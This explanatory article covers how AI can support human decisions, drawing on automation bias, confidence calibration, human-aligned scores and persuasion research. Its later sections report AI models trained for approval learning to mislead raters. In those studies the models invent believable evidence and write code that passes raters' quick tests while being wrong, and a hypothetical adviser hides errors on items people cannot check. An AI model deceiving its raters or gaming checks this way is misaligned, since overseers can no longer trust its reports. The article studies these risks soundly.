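# How AI can support human decisions with information people can check

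## What it means for AI to support a decision

Decision support is information, analysis or advice that a machine gives to a person who makes the decision. A doctor uses it when she looks at a computer's risk estimate before choosing a treatment, and so does a manager who has a chatbot summarise six bids before picking one. Pilots, ships' crews and power-plant operators have worked with automated aids for decades. Researchers in a field called human factors studied these workers and developed most of the vocabulary for describing decision support. Generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request) has widened the range of questions people ask machines, and the reply is now usually fluent prose that arrives within seconds.

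How well AI supports a decision depends only partly on how often it is right, because people reject correct answers and accept false ones.

### Four stages at which a machine can help

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that leads to an action into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can take over most of one stage and none of the next. They argued that designers should choose carefully how much of each stage to automate, because automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work.

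A search result belongs to the first stage. The machine has found and ranked some pages, but the person still has to read and interpret them. A summary belongs mostly to the second stage, analysis, but also partly to the first, because condensing forty pages into one determines which facts the reader will see. A risk score is also analysis. It combines many facts into one estimate of how likely something is, and gives no advice. A recommendation belongs to the third stage. At the fourth stage, the machine acts, and the person can at most veto or undo the action.

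Different kinds of decision support can overlap. A risk score that turns red above some cut-off is almost a recommendation, and one paragraph of a chatbot's reply can mix retrieved facts, inferences from them and advice without marking which is which. This makes the reply harder to check, because looking up a fact is a different task from testing whether the advice suits the user's aims.

The stages are useful for naming which part of the work a machine has done, but they are a weaker guide to how well the person will then perform. In a reply to another researcher's comments, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can be frustratingly far from real-life observations.

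### Reliability, convincingness and verification

Reliability is how often a source's outputs of a given kind are correct. The kind matters because a system might be nearly perfect on capital cities and poor on case law, and an average over both would hide the difference. Convincingness is how readily people accept an output, whether or not it is correct. Verification means finding out whether a particular output is correct, rather than judging whether it sounds correct. Even a highly reliable source can be wrong, so its reliability doesn't establish that a particular output is correct.

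Readers can tell immediately whether an output is convincing, but they need a track record to judge whether its source is reliable. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft report that users often treat an output's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. They attribute this partly to verification cost, which is the time, effort and skill needed to check an output. Generative systems produce a lot of material quickly, and the more there is to check, the less people want to check it.

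In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England wrote a report for the local safety advisory group, which was considering whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get tickets for a match at Aston Villa. The force wrote that the club had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, records that one interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI for the report, but later acknowledged the Copilot error in a letter to them (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

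The invented match did not cause the ban, because the group had settled on the ban on 16 October and the report containing the match was dated 24 October. But the group's chair had asked for that report as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so it was meant to influence the group. The AI had done only the first of the four stages and had recommended nothing. The sentence about the match gave an opponent, a date and a competition, which made it look like something a person had looked up, but checking a fixture list would have shown that it was false. AI was also only part of the problem. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the same report without tying any of them to AI, and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's case. People are probably least likely to check a false detail when it fits what they all already believe.

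### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trusting a machine from relying on it. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but workload, self-confidence and time also affect whether they do. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Presumably, people also use summaries they doubt when they are short of time, such as just before a meeting.

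Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation more or less than its capabilities justify. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Trust can also be too general. If a chatbot has proved reliable for translation but not for drug doses, a person who trusts it as a whole will trust its answers about doses too much.

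Over-reliance is accepting AI output that one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting output that one should have accepted. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, and users stop responding after enough false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for the fault of managers and designers who automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks.

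Measuring reliance requires both the share of correct outputs a person accepts and the share of incorrect outputs they reject. Neither is much use alone, since someone who accepts every output scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

"Should have" is also ambiguous. Passi and colleagues cite an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time on some task has an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of the answer and goes with the AI, which turns out to be wrong. This was over-reliance if we judge by outcome, but the right choice if we judge by strategy, meaning by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand. Passi and colleagues lean towards judging by strategy for generative AI, whose answers are often partly right or hard to score. Counting outcomes still shows how much damage the errors did, but it is a bad way to judge the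 person, who would have done worse over the years by ignoring the AI.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. Skitka defines two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it.

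Skitka used a simple flight simulation to measure how often people follow an automated aid's wrong directives and how often they miss events it doesn't announce. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and other instruments never did, so the right choice was clear whenever the two disagreed. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one student followed none of them. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

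The aided students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. They over-relied on it even though, if anything, they trusted it too little, which is a good reason to distinguish attitude from behaviour. The aided group still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. Subtracting the averages for the 12 events where the aid failed from these totals shows that, on the 88 events it handled properly, the aided students got about 83 right and the others about 72. On the 12 failures, the aided students got fewer than six right and the others nearly all 12. The aid was therefore beneficial in a simulation that counts every event equally, but it may be much worse than no aid where a missed fault does far more harm than a needless alarm.

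Professionals reading AI-written reports are in a different situation from students watching gauges, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both experts and novices show a related habit of monitoring an automated system too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not remove it.

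### The bridge example

A hypothetical case illustrates these terms. An engineer must decide tonight whether to close a road bridge. An AI system has processed the strain readings, inspection photographs and maintenance records, and reported a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. Leaving a faulty bridge open counts as 100 units of harm, in whatever unit the road authority uses to compare harms. Closing a sound bridge counts as 20, because of detours, slower ambulances and lost trade. Closing a faulty bridge or leaving a sound one open counts as zero.

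Write p for the chance of a dangerous fault. The expected cost of a choice is the cost of each way it can go wrong, multiplied by the chance of that happening:

- Leaving the bridge open costs 100 with probability p, so its expected cost is 100p.
- Closing it costs 20 with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 20(1 − p).

The engineer should close the bridge when 100p exceeds 20(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/6, or about 17%. At the reported 10%, the expected loss is 10 if the bridge stays open and 18 if it closes, so the engineer should leave it open. At 20%, the expected losses would be 20 and 16, so the engineer should close it.

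The threshold is far below one half because a missed fault is five times as bad as a needless closure, so the rule can call for closing a bridge that is probably sound. The rule also narrows down what the engineer has to verify. Figures of 8% and 12% are both below 1/6 and lead to the same decision tonight, so the engineer only has to check whether a competent reading of the same evidence, or evidence the system never had, could push the figure above 1/6.

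Automation bias could cause two kinds of error here. The engineer makes a commission error if they see a fresh crack in one of the photographs but leave the bridge open because the report gives 10%. An omission error occurs if nobody looks at a corroded bearing because the report contains no warning about bearings.

The 10% chance of a fault comes from the analysis stage. The threshold of 1/6 comes from the two costs, which data about steel can't supply because they express how much the authority minds one harm compared with the other. A bare recommendation to leave the bridge open combines the estimate and the threshold without showing either. Suppose the system's developers had treated the two mistakes as equally bad, which puts the threshold at one half. The system would then still recommend leaving the bridge open at a 30% chance of a fault, although by the authority's own costs the expected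 cost is 30 for leaving it open and 14 for closing it. An engineer who saw only the recommendation could not tell that the developers had weighed the two mistakes differently from the authority.

Good support must therefore be something the engineer can check and can use before the decision is due, and it must leave the decision to the engineer. It is fairly easy to meet any one of these requirements while ignoring the other two.

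Suppose the system gives the engineer everything it used: thousands of strain readings, a few hundred photographs and ten years of maintenance records. The engineer could check all of it, but that would take until morning, and traffic would keep crossing the bridge in the meantime, even if the engineer eventually decided to close it. A one-line recommendation avoids the delay, but it gives the engineer nothing to check and hides how the consequences were weighed. The system could instead give its 10% estimate with the few readings that affected it most. The engineer could then check parts of the estimate quickly and would still weigh the consequences, as it should be. But because the system chose those readings, they would not include a fault it had overlooked. The authority might also guard against delay by having the barriers come down automatically unless the engineer responds by ten o'clock.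 A slow check could then no longer leave a faulty bridge open by default, but whenever the check ran past ten, the system would make the decision instead of the engineer.

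## Reliability and stated confidence

The engineer in the bridge example compared a reported 10% chance of a fault with a threshold of 1/6. This comparison only makes sense if about 10% of the bridges given that figure are faulty, and it only helps much if bridges in worse condition get higher figures. A system can be right most of the time without meeting either condition.

People use "reliability" to mean three different things. Average accuracy is how often a source is right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a source is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

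### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Developers usually report a model's accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A score of 90% doesn't show which answers are wrong, and a user's question may be much harder than the typical test question. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models a folder of invented financial documents and asked them 41 questions about it. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, the models got 92% to 100% right on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% on questions that needed five. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 67.5%, which was a poor guide to its accuracy on the easiest questions (92%) or the hardest (38%). These figures are approximate, because only seven questions needed five look-ups and an audit found that some of the paper's conclusions depended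 on its automatic grader.

Stated confidence is supposed to fill this gap by giving the user information about the particular answer on the screen, but calibration alone doesn't ensure that it does. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, attaches "80%" to every answer and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check only 20 answers has no reason to pick one over another, and will find four of the 20 wrong answers on average.

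Suppose a different AI also answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but states 90% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% confidence in the other 20, of which eight are right. It is just as accurate and well calibrated. A user who checks the 20 answers marked 40% will find 12 of its 20 errors.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the fair point that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable, because their calibration can differ.

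An AI that states 80% confidence in every answer is calibrated if 80% of its answers are right, but its stated confidence can't help people tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar example and concludes that researchers should put discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, ahead of calibration.

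Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AI that always gives 80% scores 0.5, and the one that gives 90% or 40% scores 0.75. Both measures are easy to compute, since, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for each answer.

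A signal can also discriminate without being calibrated. If the second AI attached 99% and 95% to its answers instead of 90% and 40%, both figures would be far too high, but the user could still use them to decide which answers to check first. They would be unsuitable for a calculation like the engineer's, which needs the actual probability.

Discrimination can matter a lot to the engineer too. If ten of 100 bridges are faulty, a system that reports a 10% chance of a fault for every bridge is calibrated, but the engineer who follows it leaves them all open, for a loss of 1,000 units. A system that reports 40% for 20 bridges (eight faulty) and 2.5% for the other 80 (two faulty) is also calibrated. The engineer now closes the 20, and the loss falls to 440 units, with 240 from closing 12 sound bridges and 200 from leaving two faulty ones open.

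### How well current models state their confidence

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. On the easiest sets, most of them were underconfident. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they estimated 34% on average, when the true chance was under 10%. Across the whole test, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, estimated 53.5% on average, close to the true 54.2%. Ordinary chat models estimated 66.5%, when the true figure was 52.8%.

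More capable models can still be badly overconfident on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its ratings still partly separated the problems it solved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.71). It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician could have used the ratings to decide where to start. This evidence is limited, though, because there were only nine successes and several shared a method of proof. Choosing only problems with high ratings also favours those the model had overrated, which probably widened the gap between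 its estimates and its results.

The reliability of a stated confidence figure depends on the model. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 gave an average of 89 and was right 97% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The Brier score penalises inaccuracy as well as poor calibration, but a model that scores worse than random guessing with an accurate stated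 probability is giving its users harmful confidence figures.

Some models' stated confidence doesn't help people tell which answers are right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8% and its AUROC was 0.47, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model was also wildly overconfident. Larger models can have the same problem on particular tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. That result comes from one narrow task and shouldn't be generalised to everything these models do.

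*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was generally more informative when given after answering than before. In mathematics, the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 afterwards. The gains for factual recall were modest.

### What people read into an answer

Most chatbot users never see a confidence figure, so they have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They computed each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They also showed participants questions with the model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The study had 301 participants and covered GPT-3.5, PaLM 2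 and GPT-4o.

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy and were bad at telling which answers were right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' judgements. This confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their explanations did not convey.

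In a second round of experiments, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants rated answers that began "I am not sure" lowest, "I am somewhat sure" higher, and "I am sure" highest. They also rated longer explanations higher, but the length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty, about nine words long. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation.

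Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Participants' judgements of the AI's accuracy were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Knowing which answers to doubt mainly helps people who have another way to find the right ones. Participants followed the AI in 82% of cases. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

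The study's models are old, and the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People would probably look less overconfident with a model that is right 95% of the time, but they might be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

### When a calibrated score does not fit the person

A calibrated score is right on average over all the cases that receive it, but the person deciding often has evidence of their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, because of this, there are infinitely many situations in which no rational user can make the best decisions, even though the AI's score is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative. By "rational" they mean someone who never becomes less inclined to act because the AI's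 confidence, or their own, has gone up.

Suppose the system reports 10% for 100 bridges and 30% for another 100, and both figures are exactly right on average. The engineer inspects each bridge before seeing its figure and is worried about 40 of the 200.

| | System reports 10% | System reports 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer worried | 9 of 20 faulty (45%) | 2 of 20 faulty (10%) |
| Engineer not worried | 1 of 80 faulty (1%) | 28 of 80 faulty (35%) |

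The engineer's worry is informative, since 28% of the bridges that cause it are faulty, compared with 18% of the others. Hot weather might explain the strange top row. It could raise the strain readings and open up the joints, which would raise the system's figure and worry the engineer for no good reason. When the engineer is worried and the system's figure is low, the cause might be corrosion that strain gauges don't detect.

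With a threshold of 1/6, the engineer should close a worrying bridge when the system reports 10% and leave it open when the system reports 30%. Hardly anyone would arrive at that rule, because an engineer who closes a worrying bridge at 10% will surely close one at 30% too. The best policy that fits this pattern costs 1,720 units over the 200 bridges, compared with 1,560 for the first rule.

A condition called human alignment rules out such cases. It requires that if the person's and the AI's confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in that group. If h is the person's confidence that there is a fault and b is the AI's, then P(fault | h, b) ≤ P(fault | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′. The top row of the table violates this condition because the share of faults falls from 45% to 10% as the AI's confidence rises.

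Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. The system would first ask for the engineer's view, then report 45% or 10% to a worried engineer and 1% or 35% to an unworried one. This method needs enough past cases at every level of confidence, and it works only if people record their own view before they see the AI's.

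The paper also uses existing data from four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, the one with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment made the difference.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later varied alignment directly in a card game with 703 people. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. The AI's estimates were perfectly calibrated by design. In the least aligned group, players saw too many red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's estimate implied, and too few when it had more.

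When their first guess was the less likely colour, players in the two better aligned groups switched to the likelier one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the least aligned group. Better calibration can't explain this, since the least aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three. But the groups also saw different cards, so the difference may not come from alignment alone. A fourth group, which allows a cleaner test, saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but its AI estimates were adjusted to fit the players' own confidence. It chose the likelier colour only about two percentage points more often than the least aligned group. Adjusting the estimates seems to help a little, at least in this game.

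Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to rely on an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved that perfect alignment simplifies this learning. For example, someone with four levels of confidence, using an AI with 12, would only need to learn one cut-off on the AI's score for each of their own levels, instead of what to do in each of 48 combinations. In tests on data from two human studies, the advantage remained when alignment was imperfect, but the learner was an algorithm, and people may not learn the same way.

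### Numbers, hedges, prediction sets and abstention

A number is the most precise way to express confidence, but people don't always use numbers well. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing people a model's confidence helped them adjust their trust, but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with the model. In the paper's own experiment, decisions improved when the researchers adjusted a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices saw predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Each novice saw them in one of three displays and was later tested without the AI. The display that was best calibrated to the AI was not necessarily the best for teaching people to calibrate their own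 judgement.

Designers might respond to these results by distorting the number on purpose. That is dangerous when someone will use the number in a calculation, because an engineer who sees 20% when the evidence supports 10% could close a bridge that should stay open. Showing the number beside a verdict, as in a Google DeepMind fact-checking study that a later section describes, raises further questions.

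Verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" are easy to read, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond to them strongly. They are also vague, and they help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A hedge on every answer, like a constant 80% confidence rating, doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. A standing warning that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same problem. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one of those experiments, such a warning made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

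Yona and colleagues want models to hedge according to their internal uncertainty about each answer. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This seems achievable, but the stated confidence would reflect only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would still say it was confident.

A prediction set is a short list of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. To build one, a developer runs the model on past cases with known answers and records the probability it assigned to each right answer. The developer then finds the cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the system lists every answer at or above the cut-off, so an easy case might get one answer and a hard case five. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. The stated rate holds even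 if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

Like calibration, the 90% is an average over cases, so the lists could contain the right answer much less often for hard cases. A system could meet the guarantee by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers, which many questions people ask chatbots don't have. The person still has to choose from the list, so the method probably helps people who know something about the subject more than it would have helped the participants in the Steyvers study, who were right somewhat less often than the AI when they overrode it.

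Abstention means the system gives no answer when its confidence is low. In the earlier example of an AI that gives 90% or 40%, withholding the 20 answers marked 40% would halve the error rate from 20% to 10%, but eight of the withheld answers would be right. Stricter targets require withholding a much larger share of right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. They report that AUROC on realistic factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model would withhold about 28% of its right answers. These figures don't measure how people react when a system declines to answer. The system can also pass those cases to a person, which a later section covers.

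The engineer needs a numerical probability to decide whether to close the bridge. The bridge should stay open if the probability of a fault is 10% and close if it is 20%, but "a fault is unlikely" fits both, and a prediction set might contain just "no fault" in both cases. If the system abstains, the engineer still has to decide tonight.

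## Why convincing answers are not always right answers

People who see no confidence figure, or don't trust the one they see, tend to judge an answer by whether it convinces them. This would be a reasonable test if convincing answers were usually right, and there is a tempting argument that they are:

1. People accept answers that seem well supported.
2. Right answers are easier to support well than wrong ones.
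3. So the answers people accept tend to be right.

Trusting a convincing answer probably works when it comes from a knowledgeable friend who has no reason to mislead anyone. But an answer can seem better supported than it is, unless the listener can tell good support from bad, which often means checking the evidence.

### Do people respond to evidence?

People seem to respond to apparent evidence more than to other kinds of persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that personalised conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when the researchers told people the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to argue without facts and evidence.

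*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in politics. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK talked to AI models about political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

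However, this count includes both true and false claims. A statistic looks like support whether or not it is real, and people rarely stop mid-conversation to look it up. Citations can have a similar effect, as a later section explains.

### Are right answers easier to support?

Right answers are easier to support honestly, but an AI can also invent support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, at random. The researchers' automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so if right answers were easier to support, the AI should have been much better at arguing against the theories than for them.

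A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed lowered belief in a theory by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. However, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour, and a later conversation correcting the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief.

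The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of those it made for the theories, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before. So right answers seem easier to support than wrong ones when the AI has to stick to the truth, but a listener can't tell from the conversation whether it has. Mostly accurate claims also seem able to make a false theory more believable, since belief still rose by 4.6 points.

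Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found much the same with quiz questions, which are easier to settle than conspiracy theories. Each question had two possible answers, and people were paid for getting it right. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, people were right 82.4% of the time, and when it argued for the wrong one, 55.1%. Claude's arguments for wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than its arguments for right answers raised it. Claude was also more persuasive than humans in both directions, even though the humans were paid when they succeeded.

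The study also suggests that Claude was more persuasive partly because it used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", than the human persuaders did. This was the only feature of its language that consistently helped to explain its advantage. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people take confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

Over the ten questions, people became less likely to go along with Claude when it was wrong, but not significantly less likely when it was right. Among people who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, later agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. People who know some of the answers can recognize a bad adviser this way, provided the adviser also gives bad answers to the questions they know.

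### Two advisers

An adviser might give bad answers only to questions the listener can't check. Suppose two AI advisers each report to an engineer on 100 bridges. For 60 of them, they report whether there is a visible crack, which the engineer can check in a photograph. For the other 40, they report whether the steel has corroded under the paint, which the engineer can't check.

The developers trained one adviser to give correct reports by scoring them against what workers found when they took old bridges apart. They trained a second adviser to give convincing reports by scoring it on whether engineers accepted them. The two advisers behave identically on visible cracks. Engineers reject any report that contradicts the photograph, so the second adviser also has to describe these cracks correctly to have its reports accepted.

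Engineers have to judge hidden corrosion by the look of the paint. Suppose the paint looks sound on all 40 bridges, but ten of them have corroded. The adviser trained to be right reports all ten, but the engineer sees nothing wrong and rejects five of those reports. The adviser trained to be believed reports that all 40 bridges are sound, and the engineer accepts every report.

| | Trained to be right | Trained to be believed |
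|---|---|---|
| Right about visible cracks | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Right about hidden corrosion | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Reports accepted | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The engineer's own checks can't distinguish the two advisers, because both are equally likely to have a perfect record on cracks. An engineer who starts out thinking the chances are even should still think so after 60 correct reports, or 6,000. The acceptance rate is misleading, because it is higher for the adviser that missed ten corroded bridges.

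The example only works if the second adviser can tell which reports the engineer can check. If it couldn't, or if its developers had stripped the paint from a random sample of bridges and scored it on the results, training would also have rewarded it for being right about corrosion. A later section covers ways of trusting what one can't check, including having two AIs argue against each other.

### Training for approval

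Developers have often trained chatbots much as the second adviser was trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers train another model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. An answer's correctness affects its score only as far as the raters notice it.

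Let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *a* the chance that raters approve a right answer, and *w* the chance that they approve a wrong one. The share of answers they approve is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)*w*.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. The model could raise this to 65% by getting 83% of its answers right. It could also reach 65% without getting any more answers right, if its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them. Training tends to produce whichever change is easier. The average reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one is the difference between the two approval rates, so it shrinks as raters get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

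*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this happening in models that are tiny by today's standards. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

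Training increased the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. Raters became much more likely to accept wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
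| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs as the untrained models'. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the outputs had become harder to judge. On the questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and no longer argued for both answers at once. The programs became harder to read, so raters had to depend on their own tests, which the wrong programs were now more likely to pass. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the rater's first test.

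The researchers also trained models directly on correctness, creating a real version of the two advisers. These models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. But on the questions, their explanations were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure. Training a model only to be right can therefore produce correct answers that people have no good reason to accept.

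These results show that the problem can arise without anyone intending it, but not how common it is in current chatbots. The raters had only a few minutes, and more time might have helped them. The programming reward was also an automatic substitute for human approval. Raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers chose a reward that could give full marks to code that passed a quick check.

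### Training to change minds

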